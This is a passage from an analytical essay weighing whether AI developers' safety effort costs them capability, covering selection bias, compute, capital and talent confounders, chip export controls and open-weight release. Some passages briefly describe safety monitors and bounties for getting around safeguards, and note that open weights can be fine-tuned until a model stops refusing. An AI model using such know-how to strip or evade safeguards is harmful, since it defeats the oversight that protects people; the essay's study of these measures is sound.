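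| Poor and cautious | 25 | 0 |

The 50 bold developers have an average position of (3 + 1)/2 = 2, and the 50 cautious ones have (2 + 0)/2 = 1. The difference of 1 is the true effect of caution. If a researcher looks only at developers with a position of at least 1, because nobody has heard of the others, the poor and cautious developers are left out. The bold average is still 2, but the only cautious developers left are rich, so their average is also 2. The comparison then shows no effect, although caution still sets every cautious developer back by 1.

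If wealth adds 3 instead of 2, the same cut makes caution look helpful, because the surviving bold developers average (4 + 1)/2 = 2.5 and the surviving cautious ones average 3. A stricter cut can remove the bias. In the original example, keeping only developers with a position of at least 2 leaves the rich ones, who differ only in caution, so the comparison correctly shows that caution lowers a developer's position by 1.

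The choice of companies can also make caution seem to weaken a developer's position when it doesn't. Suppose boldness has no effect on position, and a researcher includes every developer that is either rich or well known for its caution. The bold developers in the sample are all rich, and their average position is 2. The cautious group includes poor developers with a position of 0, so it averages 1, and caution seems to lower a developer's position by 1. This could happen in a comparison that includes small companies because of their reputation for safety but leaves out the many obscure start-ups that do no safety work.

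Real comparisons leave out some developers. Inflection AI was among the seven companies that made voluntary safety commitments at the White House in July 2023, but Microsoft hired its leaders and most of its staff in March 2024. A few months later, Amazon hired the chief executive and part of the team of Adept, another start-up. The Future of Life Institute published its first safety index, covering six companies, in November 2024, so neither start-up could be graded in its original form.

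The index also leaves out companies that have launched little or nothing. It doesn't grade Safe Superintelligence, led by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, or Thinking Machines Lab, led by OpenAI's former chief technology officer Mira Murati. FutureSearch lists both among the new companies that hire senior people from the leading developers. When Sutskever and his co-founders started Safe Superintelligence in 2024, they said they would not sell anything before they had built a safe superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than people. A company that keeps to such a plan gives up all its sales until then, which is about as much safety effort as a company can make, but it cannot qualify for an index that mainly selects companies by the models they have released.

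The missing developers could bias the result in either direction, depending on how cautious they were. If most were careful companies that ran out of money, a comparison of the survivors understates how much caution holds companies back. If most were start-ups that did little safety work and failed anyway, adding them would make the link between safety and capability even stronger. A researcher could find out by listing every company that was training large language models at the end of 2022 and following all of them, including those that later closed or were sold. It would be hard to grade the safety effort of companies that no longer exist and published little.

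## How do compute, capital and talent distort the comparison?

The developers with the best safety grades tend to have more chips, more money and probably more skilled staff. All three are likely confounders because they can affect both capability and safety effort. Even a perfect measure of safety effort, applied to the right companies, would therefore not be enough to show how much caution slows a developer down.

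### How large the distortion can be

Suppose that a developer's capability depends only on its safety effort S and its compute C:

capability = a + τS + βC

Here τ is the true effect of one more unit of safety effort, which is negative if caution sets developers back. β is the effect of compute, and a is a constant. C counts tenfold increases, so going from 100,000 chips to a million raises C by 1. Suppose also that the more cautious developers tend to have more compute, for whatever reason:

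C = c + δS

Putting this expression for C into the equation for capability gives

capability = (a + βc) + (τ + βδ)S

A researcher who compares safety effort with capability and leaves out compute will therefore measure τ + βδ. In words:

naive slope = true effect + (effect of compute on capability) × (how much compute rises with safety effort)

Statisticians call the product at the end omitted-variable bias. For example, suppose each unit of safety effort costs a developer 2 points of capability, ten times as much compute adds 10 points, and each unit of safety effort goes with half a tenfold more compute, or about 3.2 times as much. The naive slope is −2 + 10 × 0.5 = +3. Two developers that follow these rules would look like this:

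| Developer | Safety effort | Chips | Effect of safety effort | Effect of compute | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 100,000 | −2 | 0 | 148 |
| B | 2 | 316,000 | −4 | +5 | 151 |

An observer who didn't know about the chips would see Developer B 3 points ahead and conclude that caution helps. If the cautious developer had 3.2 times less compute instead, the naive slope would be −2 − 5 = −7.

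### Compute

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five American developers were using at the end of 2025. The estimates are measured in H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, and cover research, training and running models for customers. The table lists them alongside the safety grades and capability scores from summer 2026.

| Company | Safety score | Capability score | Compute, in H100 equivalents | 90% range |
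|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | 161.00 | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | 161.29 | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | 155.07 | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Meta | 1.32 | 154.57 | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| xAI | 0.65 | 148.94 | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

Epoch AI believes these five developers had more compute than any others in 2025 and 2026 (*Our estimates of how much computing power is used*, 2026). Its figures for Google DeepMind and Meta are the least certain, because it has to guess how much of the parent company's compute reaches the AI lab.

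More compute improves a developer's models because the developer can train larger ones and run more experiments. Epoch AI estimates that a million H100s could handle dozens of GPT-4-sized training runs at once. But a developer's total compute overstates how much goes into research. OpenAI, for example, used about half of its compute in 2025 to serve customers.

More compute can also raise safety effort, because a developer with plenty of chips can more easily spare some. Anthropic said that about 6 percent of its AI research compute went to safety work in a sample week in July 2026 (Wang and Soni, 2026, *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*). A developer with half as much research compute would have half as many chips for safety if it gave up the same share.

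But extra compute doesn't always make developers more careful. *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax* summarises a model that Robert Trager and Nicholas Emery-Xu helped to build, in which developers divide their spending between safety and performance. Safety tends to be high if one developer has an overwhelming advantage, such as much cheaper compute, because that developer faces little pressure. A small advantage can be worse for safety than none, since the developers just behind may cut safety to catch up. So we can't tell from theory alone whether δ is positive or negative.

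Among the five companies, δ is positive (0.18). In a straight-line fit, each additional grade point goes with about 1.5 times as much compute and 6.0 more capability points. If ten times as much compute adds 10 points, as in the example, compute accounts for 1.8 of those 6.0 points.

Compute could account for all 6.0 points only if a tenfold increase added 33 points, which is probably too much. OpenAI roughly quadrupled its compute in both 2024 and 2025, and the best score on Epoch's index has lately risen by about 14 points a year. Quadrupling is 0.6 of a tenfold increase on a logarithmic scale, so even if extra compute had caused all of that progress, a tenfold increase would have added about 23 points. Compute would then account for 4.3 of the 6.0 points, and caution would still appear to help slightly.

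Epoch AI's ranges allow a different answer. If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were at the top of their ranges and Meta and xAI at the bottom, δ would be 0.34 and compute could account for 7.8 points. The naive slope of 6.0 would then hide a loss of 1.8 points per grade from caution. This is unlikely, because all five estimates would have to be far off, each in the direction that produces this result.

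The correction should also count the compute that developers use, rather than what they or their parent companies own. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle own 71 percent of the world's AI compute, while OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs. Google owned about 5 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025 and Meta 2.3 million, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Across the five developers, the rank correlation between safety grade and compute is 0.7 for compute used but about −0.56 for compute owned by them or their parent companies. Adjusting for owned compute would therefore correct in the wrong direction, making caution look even more helpful than in the naive comparison.

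The end-2025 figures fit the models of summer 2026 reasonably well but are already out of date for later ones. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Josh You in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, while OpenAI's spending is growing only threefold a year.

### Developers that break the pattern

xAI looks like a company with enormous compute and little caution that has still failed to take the lead. If so, compute would be a poor explanation for who is ahead. Its Colossus 2 site can draw about 946 megawatts, more than the average demand of San Diego. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts it second in November, between a site that Amazon runs for Anthropic (1,037 megawatts) and OpenAI's site in Abilene (824).

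But a company's largest site is a poor guide to its total compute. At the end of 2025 xAI was using about a third as much compute as OpenAI, the least of the five developers. xAI, which has a failing safety grade, has since agreed to rent all of its older site, Colossus 1, and part of Colossus 2 to Anthropic, which has the best grade. Hindustan Times (2026) reported that the deal is worth up to $120.5 billion. A company that rents out a whole data centre probably isn't short of chips for its own research, so something else may be holding xAI back.

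Among the American companies, xAI fits the confounder explanation quite well, since it has the least compute, the lowest safety grade and the weakest model. But compute doesn't explain all of its deficit. Anthropic had 1.9 times as much, which at a generous 23 points per tenfold increase would account for 6.7 points of the 12.1-point gap between them. The remaining 5.4 points equal more than four months of progress and favor Anthropic, whereas a large advantage from skipping safety work would have favored xAI. xAI also scored lower in the summer than Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek, which had less compute. It later moved up the Artificial Analysis ranking, so its weak position may have been partly due to release dates.

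Anthropic, by contrast, did better than its compute would suggest. It had about two-thirds of OpenAI's compute and reportedly spent just over 40 percent as much on cloud computing in 2024 and 2025, yet their best models were almost level. Google DeepMind probably had more compute than Anthropic, but its best model scored 6 points lower.

Journalists usually attribute Anthropic's position to its choice of market. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) attributes it largely to an early focus on business customers, and Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* (2026) to early work on training models to write code. That choice could be another confounder, because businesses that let a model work on their software want it to be secure and predictable. Selling to them may improve both a developer's revenue and its safety practices, even if its managers care no more about safety than its rivals'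 managers do.

### Capital

Anthropic's finances are the best documented, because in October 2026 it filed a prospectus, the document a company must publish before selling shares to the public. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded from this filing that the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion. In *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic’s business after IPO announcement*, Muppidi and Hirsch (2026) give about $132 billion in cash and readily accessible investments at the end of June. By either figure, Anthropic had used up little of its investors' money, but $65 billion of that money had arrived only in May, in a single funding round.

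In November, Anthropic sold shares and planned private placements together worth more than $107 billion, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). Its founders sold about $2 billion of these shares, so roughly $105 billion would go to the company before fees.

The figures for other developers measure different things:

- OpenAI told investors in October that its annualised revenue had reached $50 billion, and it was reportedly seeking money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026).
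- SpaceX, which owns xAI, raised $75 billion in June by WGCU's account and $86 billion according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026). Some of that may pay for rockets.
- Google planned in June to raise $80 billion for its AI expansion.
- Google, Meta, Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle together made $230 billion of capital investments in the third quarter of 2026, according to Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI* (2026).

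Researchers can't use these numbers to rank companies by capital. A start-up's cash and Google's yearly profits are both capital, but Google can also spend its profits on search or pay them out to shareholders.

Capital raises capability mainly by buying compute and talent. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, more than half of its revenue. Capital's effect on safety effort is less clear, because a rich company can afford to turn down a contract or hold back a model, but its investors may object. In its prospectus, Anthropic called its safety work "resource-intensive" and said it had to divide limited funds between compute, staff and safety. It also warned that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors," as The New Republic (2026) reported.

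That warning is weak evidence that caution sets developers back, even though it is close to that claim and comes from the company best placed to know. Companies use this part of a prospectus to list anything that could go wrong, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits. Mowshowitz also suspects that Anthropic understates in the filing how much it would sacrifice for safety, because it has to appeal to investors.

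Investors' influence on a company depends on who controls it. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a trust, whose members have no financial stake, that can elect a majority of the board. The founders hold 50.1 percent of the votes on most other matters. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg controls 60.4 percent of the votes with 13.4 percent of the economic ownership. Outside investors have limited power at both companies, yet Anthropic's safety score is twice Meta's. Companies with the same amount of capital can therefore put very different amounts of effort into safety, depending on what the people in charge want.

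Capital and compute are also hard to separate. Amazon has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, which has committed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon. Google has committed up to $40 billion to Anthropic, which has committed about $114.5 billion to Google. A researcher who treated capital and compute as separate confounders would often count the same deal twice.

### Talent

Talent is harder to count than chips, because a headcount weights a leading researcher and a new graduate equally. A developer's talent also partly reflects its capital and compute, since both help it attract researchers. In 2025 Meta tried to catch up by recruiting, and Epoch AI reports that Zuckerberg offered top researchers enormous pay packages and promised his new lab "industry-leading levels of compute."

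In December 2025 Meta's models still trailed, although it had more compute than most of the graded companies. Its large gain in capability came over the next six months, after it had recruited new researchers. Without Meta, the correlation between changes in safety grade and changes in capability falls from 0.55 to 0.32. The new researchers explain Meta's gain much better than its slightly higher safety grade does. But Meta also moved chips toward frontier AI in late 2025, so it is hard to separate the effect of the researchers from that of the compute.

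Talent can confound the comparison even when developers aren't competing on pay. Anthropic began in 2021, when researchers left OpenAI because they were concerned that it wasn't on a path to develop AI safely. The new company therefore had both experienced staff and a commitment to caution from the start. Those people might have built strong models however much safety work they did, but anyone making a simple comparison would credit the result to the safety work.

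Talent is also a mediator if, as Amodei says, responsible practices draw recruits to Anthropic. The estimate should then include this gain in talent, because a company that dropped the practices would lose it.

The two roles need opposite treatment. Suppose one unit of safety effort slows a developer by 2 points but attracts researchers who add 1.5 points, for a total effect of −0.5. Suppose also that richer developers do more safety work and hire better researchers, which adds 3 points per unit of safety effort to the naive comparison.

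| Method | Calculation | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore talent | −2 + 1.5 + 3 | +2.5 |
| Compare developers with equal talent | −2 | −2 |
| Compare developers with equal wealth | −2 + 1.5 | −0.5 |

Only comparing equally wealthy developers correctly measures how much caution reduces a developer's lead. This comparison excludes the advantage from researchers attracted by money but counts the advantage from researchers attracted by caution. Comparing equally talented developers excludes both, which makes caution appear to reduce the lead four times as much as it does.

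Adjusting for talent can also introduce a bias through money. Suppose Anthropic and a less cautious rival have equally good researchers. If caution helped Anthropic recruit, the rival must have attracted its researchers with something else, such as higher pay. A company that can pay more can also buy more chips, so the rival will tend to do better for reasons unrelated to its lack of caution. The comparison would then exaggerate even the 2-point slowdown.

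A researcher could avoid these problems by measuring each company's talent before the company became cautious. That might work for a developer that became cautious later, but Anthropic was cautious from the start, so it has no earlier period to measure.

It is also unclear how much talent a developer attracts by being cautious. Mowshowitz doubts the reasons that candidates give, and money is a strong motive to join, since observers expected Anthropic's listing to make thousands of its current and former staff millionaires. If rivals copy Anthropic's practices, as Amodei wants them to, its recruiting advantage will shrink, and later comparisons will find a smaller benefit than early ones.

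### Why nine companies are too few

Researchers usually deal with confounders through multiple regression, which estimates the effect of safety effort while holding the other variables constant. Each added variable leaves less data for estimating that effect. For the five developers in Epoch AI's compute estimates, adjusting for compute alone changes the safety slope from 6.0 to 5.7 points per grade, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about −6 to +17. In the same regression, ten times as much compute adds an estimated 1.6 points, with an interval from −50 to +53. The data from these five companies are therefore compatible with caution greatly hurting a developer, greatly helping it or making no difference.

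Using all nine companies would help only a little. The naive slope for all nine is 7.5 points per grade. The table shows how the margin of error around a slope like this grows as a researcher adjusts for more variables. The calculation assumes that the random variation in capability stays the same and that the added variables together predict two-thirds of the variation in safety grades, as compute does among the five companies.

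| Variables adjusted for | Companies left over to estimate chance variation | Margin of error, in points per grade |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | ±4.7 |
| 1 | 6 | ±8.3 |
| 3 | 4 | ±9.5 |
| 5 | 2 | ±14.7 |
| 7 | 0 | Impossible to calculate |

Adjusting for compute, capital and talent would give a margin of error of ±9.5 points, or about eight months of progress in either direction. The margin could be narrower if the three variables explained much of the difference in capability. It would be wider if, as seems likely, they predicted safety grades better than compute does alone. If the nine companies amount to only four independent cases, as the grouping by pledges and home country suggested, adjusting for even two variables would leave no degrees of freedom.

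The true effect may be far too small to find this way. In its sample week, Anthropic gave 6 percent of its research compute to safety. If the pace of research grows with the square root of compute, as in Gan's model, that share slows research by about 3 percent, which is 11 days or 0.4 points a year. Testing delays and forgone sales would add to this, perhaps by much more. But even detecting a loss of 2 points per grade, after adjusting for three variables, would require roughly 90 companies, and there aren't that many frontier developers.

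Following the same nine companies for several years would add less new information than one might expect from the number of observations, because companies tend to gain compute, capital and talent together. Meta, for example, hired researchers and moved chips to frontier AI within a few months.

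## How do export controls and open-weight release distort the comparison?

Three of the nine graded companies (Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai) are Chinese. They have low safety grades, and the United States has restricted their access to the best AI chips since October 2022. A comparison of all nine companies therefore mixes the effect of caution with the effect of limited access to chips. DeepSeek, Z.ai and the French company Mistral publish the parameters of their best models. This practice, called open-weight release, affects both a developer's safeguards and its sales.

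### How chip controls limited Chinese developers

Caixin's *Export Restriction Timeline* (2025) begins in August 2022, when the US government limited sales of some chip-design software. In October 2022 it required companies to get a licence before exporting certain advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Licences were hard to get, and the law firm Morgan Lewis (2026) describes a "blanket presumption of denial" for high-end AI chips. The government also restricted components for chipmaking machines, which made it harder for China to build its own, according to *Where the Chips Fall*, from the Washington think tank CSIS.

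The main changes since then were:

- **October 2023:** A new rule, in force from 17 November, closed loopholes in the first one, as the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg explained. Nvidia designed a weaker chip, the H20, that it could still sell in China.
- **December 2024:** The government restricted exports of the fast memory that AI chips need and added 140 organisations to its trade blacklist.
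- **January 2025:** The Biden administration set limits on chip exports worldwide. The Trump administration withdrew them in May, but the restrictions on China stayed in place.
- **January 2026:** The government began to consider exports of Nvidia's H200 and similar chips case by case, as announced in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026).

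The last change probably did little to help the Chinese models of summer 2026, which came out within months of it. Timewell, which publishes a calendar of chip regulations, also reports that China itself stopped the H200 at customs.

*Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack 2026), from the research organisation Forethought, estimates that the United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China. Export controls may not be responsible for all of this gap. Anthropic, which has an interest in keeping Chinese rivals short of chips, credits both the controls and American innovation. The Astral Codex Ten post *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* puts the ratio at ten to one and points out that China has had no equivalent of the American boom in data-centre spending. Chinese developers might have had less compute even without the controls.

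### How far behind this puts them

ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow American work. They follow it partly through distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. They can also copy methods that others have shown to work, and buy training data that has become cheaper since the leaders used it.

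The longer figure is based on work by the Institute for Progress (IFP), another think tank. IFP estimates that the top American developers have about 16 times as much compute as Chinese ones, which by itself should put the Americans about 13 months ahead. It then estimates that Chinese developers make up about half of that gap, or 6.5 months, through distillation.

Parrack's figure for individual companies is much lower. He thinks a leading American developer has about 3.5 times as much compute as a Chinese counterpart. If 16 times as much compute is worth 13 months, and each further doubling is worth the same, then 3.5 times as much is worth

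13 × log(3.5) / log(16) = 5.9 months.

By Parrack's estimate, the compute gap alone accounts for nearly all of the lag, so distillation has done little to reduce it. By IFP's estimate, the compute gap alone would put Chinese developers twice as far behind as they are, but distillation makes up half of that distance. By either estimate, the compute gap is enough to explain why Chinese developers trail, even if safety effort makes no difference.

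Some people reply that Chinese developers make up for having fewer chips by using compute more efficiently. In Epoch AI's data on open and closed models, DeepSeek-V3.2 used about a sixteenth of GPT-5's estimated training compute, came out four months later and scored only 3.5 points lower. But a company that follows the leaders needs less compute for the same result, so this example could reflect either greater efficiency or the advantage of following. ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese developers are more efficient, because companies with more chips can run more experiments and so should find more efficiency improvements.

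### What a pooled comparison credits to caution

Chip controls slow developers down without obviously making them less careful. But the companies they affect have low safety grades for other reasons, so the chip shortage makes caution appear to help developers stay ahead.

To see how large the distortion could be, suppose chips account for 6.5 months of the Chinese developers' lag. At 14 points a year, that is 7.6 points on Epoch AI's index. The table adds them to the scores of the three Chinese companies.

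| Company | Safety rank | Capability score | Score corrected for chips | Corrected capability rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1 | 161.00 | 161.00 | 2 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 161.29 | 161.29 | 1 |
| Google DeepMind | 3 | 155.07 | 155.07 | 6 |
| Meta | 4 | 154.57 | 154.57 | 7 |
| Z.ai | 5 | 152.72 | 160.32 | 4 |
| Alibaba | 6 | 153.19 | 160.79 | 3 |
| xAI | 7 | 148.94 | 148.94 | 8 |
| DeepSeek | 8 | 149.73 | 157.33 | 5 |
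| Mistral | 9 | 135.29 | 135.29 | 9 |

Correcting for the Chinese companies' limited access to chips lowers the rank correlation between safety and capability from 0.95 to 0.67. This correction is probably too generous to them, since it attributes nearly all of their lag to chips and treats them as if they had as much compute as the best-supplied American developers. It makes no such adjustment for Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, although they too had less compute than OpenAI.

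Distillation distorts the comparison in the opposite direction, because it lets less cautious companies benefit from the work of more cautious ones. It also makes the three Chinese companies less independent of each other. CNAS (2026), a national security think tank, notes that once one Chinese developer has distilled an American model, others can distil from the Chinese one. Distillation also makes it harder to measure what a leader loses by pausing, since its followers then have less to copy.

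One remedy is to compare companies only with others from the same country. Among the five American companies, the rank correlation between safety and capability is 0.9. Chip controls cannot explain this, because none of the five is subject to them. Among the three Chinese companies the correlation is 0.5, but half of all orderings of three companies would give a correlation at least that high. The safety and capability rankings differ only in the order of Z.ai and Alibaba, whose safety scores are 0.01 apart.

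Across both countries, random orderings within each country would match this closely about 1 time in 40, compared with 1 in 5,670 for the pooled comparison. Mistral drops out because it has no French rival in the index. The five American companies still differ in compute, capital and talent, so comparing within a country removes one confounder but leaves even fewer companies to control for the others.

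### Safety work that the law requires

Chinese law requires AI developers to do some safety work, whether or not their managers want to. According to the Future of Life Institute, they must register their algorithms with the authorities, assess a service's security before launch, label AI-generated content and record where their training data came from. Fines can reach 50 million yuan or 5 percent of turnover, and regulators can suspend a service or remove it from app stores. But no binding national rule covers frontier risks, such as a model helping someone build a weapon.

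The grades roughly follow this pattern. Z.ai and Alibaba got a C− for Current Harms, which includes the labelling of AI-generated content, while Meta got a D− and xAI an F. Both Chinese companies failed Risk Assessment and Existential Safety, where the law requires little of them. DeepSeek operates under the same law and got only a D− for Current Harms, so a company's own choices matter too.

The institute's reviewers wrote that all three companies' ratings largely reflect regulation "rather than independent safety leadership". This makes it harder to measure how much safety effort slows a developer, because a legal requirement applies to every company in the country. If registering algorithms slows all Chinese developers by a month, the delay won't show up in a comparison between Alibaba and DeepSeek, and in a comparison between Alibaba and OpenAI it will be mixed with the effect of chip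 controls. Since the same three companies face both Chinese law and American chip controls, no statistical adjustment can separate the two effects.

The grades may also understate how much safety work Chinese companies do. Five of the ten indicators for Information Sharing reward voluntary steps, and voluntary commitments are much more common in the United States. The institute acknowledges that Chinese companies may make fewer such commitments because their government expects different things, and it gave reviewers a summary of Chinese rules to reduce the bias. If some bias remains, Chinese developers are more careful than their grades suggest but still trail in capability, so the pooled comparison exaggerates how closely caution and capability go together.

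### Open-weight release

When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download and run the model, or train it on a few examples of harmful requests and answers until it stops refusing. The developer cannot block that person's account or withdraw the model. DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral all publish the weights of their best models without safeguards that resist such tampering, according to the Future of Life Institute.

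This probably has little direct effect on their grades. Tampering is one of nine indicators in one of six domains, so if reviewers weighted the domain's indicators equally, it could change the overall score by at most 4.3 / (9 × 6) = 0.08. The privacy indicator counts open weights in a company's favour, since users can run the model without sending the company their data. The three companies do badly mainly for other reasons, such as publishing no safety framework.

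Open-weight release can affect a developer's lead for reasons unrelated to caution. Other companies can host the model and sell access to it, which takes sales from the developer. Rivals can also study the model and build on it, which narrows the developer's lead. Publishing weights suits a company that is behind, because it has fewer sales to lose and can attract users who would otherwise choose a stronger model. OpenAI, Google and xAI have published weights only for models weaker than their best. If trailing companies choose open release, and open release weakens safeguards, less cautious companies will tend to trail even if caution has no effect on speed.

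The choice also overlaps heavily with nationality:

| Country | Publishes the weights of its best models | Keeps them private |
|---|---|---|
| United States | none | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI |
| China | DeepSeek, Z.ai | Alibaba |
| France | Mistral | none |

Only China has companies in both columns. Alibaba and Z.ai have almost the same safety score, and their best models are less than half a point apart, which is under two weeks of progress. This suggests that publishing weights makes little difference to capability, but the evidence is a single pair of companies.

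Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months, or 8 points on Epoch AI's index. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) notes that the gap has widened slightly from the three months Epoch estimated in October 2025. *Open-weight models*, also from Epoch, lists a larger gap of six to seven months on cyber tasks, found in October 2026. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI models, cautions that Epoch's index tests models in a simple standard setup, not with the coding tools their developers train them to use.

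Epoch's four-month figure can't show how far ahead careful developers are, even if open release is considered careless, because it compares the best model of each type and most of the strongest open models come from Chinese companies that are short of chips. The figure also depends on which models companies choose to release openly. In August 2025 OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b, which scored 140.79, and two days later released GPT-5, a closed model, which scored 150.00. The two scores are almost eight months of progress apart, although both models came from one company with the same managers and safety teams.

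### Meta's move from open to closed models

Studying a change within one company removes differences between countries and companies from the comparison. Meta was the best-known American developer of open-weight models, through its Llama family. In April 2026 it released a closed model, Muse Spark. Bloomberg's *Meta Debuts First AI Model From New Superintelligence Group* (2026) calls this a pivot from Meta's previous strategy. Fortune (2026) noted that Muse Spark was at first even less open than rivals' paid models, because Meta used it mainly in its own products.

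Between December 2025 and summer 2026, Meta's best capability score rose by 21.5 points, or about 18 months of progress at the usual rate, and its safety score rose slightly. A simple before-and-after comparison would suggest that closing its models, or taking more care, moved Meta forward. But much else changed between the last Llama model and Muse Spark:

- **Leadership:** In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49 percent of Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, and made its co-founder Alexandr Wang chief AI officer, as *Life After Llama* reports.
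- **Staff:** Meta's recruiting drive of 2025 brought in new researchers.
- **Spending:** Meta planned capital investments of $115–135 billion for 2026, according to AI Tool Briefing's *Meta Goes Closed-Source*, and was investing in a new data centre called Hyperion.
- **Training methods:** Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) describes a nine-month rebuild of the process for training its models. Meta claims that the new process needs less than a tenth of the compute that Llama 4 Maverick needed to reach the same capability.
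- **Safety:** Meta updated its safety framework, filtered its training data and tested the model for dangerous abilities before and after adding safeguards.

The new training methods could account for much of the gain. If 16 times as much compute is worth 13 months, or about 15 points, then ten times as much is worth about 12.6 points. Meta's improvement in efficiency would then explain more than half of the 21.5-point gain, though this estimate relies on Meta's own figures. The small rise in Meta's safety score could explain the whole gain only if each grade point added almost 100 capability points, and the comparison of all nine companies gives 7.5 per grade point.

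Meta's change of leadership is itself a confounder. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute noticed that Meta's attitude to the risks of advanced AI shifted after the reshuffle, which also brought in the people who built the stronger model. The new managers could therefore have raised both Meta's safety effort and its capability, with neither affecting the other.

Closing the model was not clearly a safety decision either. It allows safeguards that work only while Meta runs the model, such as filters on what users ask. But Bloomberg describes the overhaul behind it as an attempt to keep pace with rivals, and Mark Zuckerberg said the Muse family would include new open models, according to Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026). The overhaul also did not put Meta in the lead. In July its next model, Muse Spark 1.1, still trailed Anthropic's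 and OpenAI's best models on a coding leaderboard, Fortune (2026) reported.

### Mistral, which publishes weights but faces no chip controls

Mistral is the only graded company that publishes the weights of its best models but is not subject to the export controls on China. The institute calls Mistral's last place on safety "European dissonance", because the European Union leads the world in AI safety regulation. Mistral's leaders consistently play down frontier risks, and the company has no published safety framework. So strict laws do not guarantee good grades, at least before regulators enforce them.

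Mistral has the weakest model of the nine without facing the chip controls, but open release and a lack of caution cannot fully explain its position. DeepSeek also publishes its weights and also has a failing grade, yet it did better while facing the controls. Its R1 model of May 2025 scored 142.19, about 7 points more than Mistral Medium 3 from the same month. The two scores come from different editions of Epoch's index, but the differences between editions are too small to close the gap. Compute is an obvious candidate for what else held Mistral back, since Epoch AI estimates that it had less than any of the five large American developers. AlgeriaTech's *The Company That Championed Open Source Just Changed Course* reports that Mistral is also moving towards selling access to businesses.

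Mistral has too much influence on the overall result for a single company. Without it, the naive slope falls from 7.5 capability points per safety grade to 5.2. Also adding 7.6 points to the Chinese companies' scores, to correct for chip export controls, reduces the slope to 2.1 points, or less than two months of progress. The 95 percent margin of error is ±4.9 points, so the adjusted comparison is compatible with each safety grade putting a developer anywhere from six months ahead to more than two months behind.

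## Does being ahead make a developer more cautious?

Being ahead probably makes a developer somewhat more cautious, and this would distort the comparison even if researchers could adjust perfectly for chips, money and talent. If a lead makes a developer more careful, careful developers will tend to be ahead whether or not their care slows them down.

Being ahead could make a developer more cautious in three ways. Several companies have promised stronger safeguards for models above a certain capability, and only advanced developers have such models. Some promises apply only while a company is ahead of its rivals, or while its rivals are careful too. And successful companies have more money to spare for safety.

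### Safeguards that start at a capability threshold

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its plan for managing catastrophic risks, formerly sorted protections into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Under the version in force in May 2025, a model needed ASL-3 protections if it could significantly help people with basic scientific training make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or if Anthropic could not show that the model was far enough below that threshold.

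Claude Sonnet 3.7 was far enough below to stay at ASL-2. Claude Opus 4 did clearly better on some weapons-related tests, so Anthropic released it under ASL-3 as a precaution, without having settled whether it had crossed the threshold. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the step included:

- separate AI models that monitor what users ask and what Claude answers, and block help with biological weapons;
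- more than 100 new security controls, such as requiring a second person's approval before an employee can access the model's parameters;
- rewards for outsiders who find ways around the safeguards.

Anthropic also had 5.2 percent of its employees in security and related jobs, just inside the 5 to 10 percent that the standard anticipated. It called the extra computing for the monitoring models moderate but gave no figure, and it claimed that stricter code reviews did not slow its engineers significantly.

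At the same time, Anthropic released a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 4, under ASL-2. The same managers and safety teams were responsible for both models, and the more capable one got more protection. This is good evidence that capability raises safety effort within a company, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic has a threshold. Z.ai, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral have published no safety framework, so their own rules would not require them to do anything if they built a stronger model.

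OpenAI's levels for hacking ability work in a similar way. According to its system card, GPT-5.3-Codex, released in February 2026, was the first model OpenAI treated as High at launch. OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* on 1 September that Astra was its first model to reach the next level, Critical, which requires stronger safeguards. OpenAI believes that Astra, with the right tools and access, can find unknown security flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

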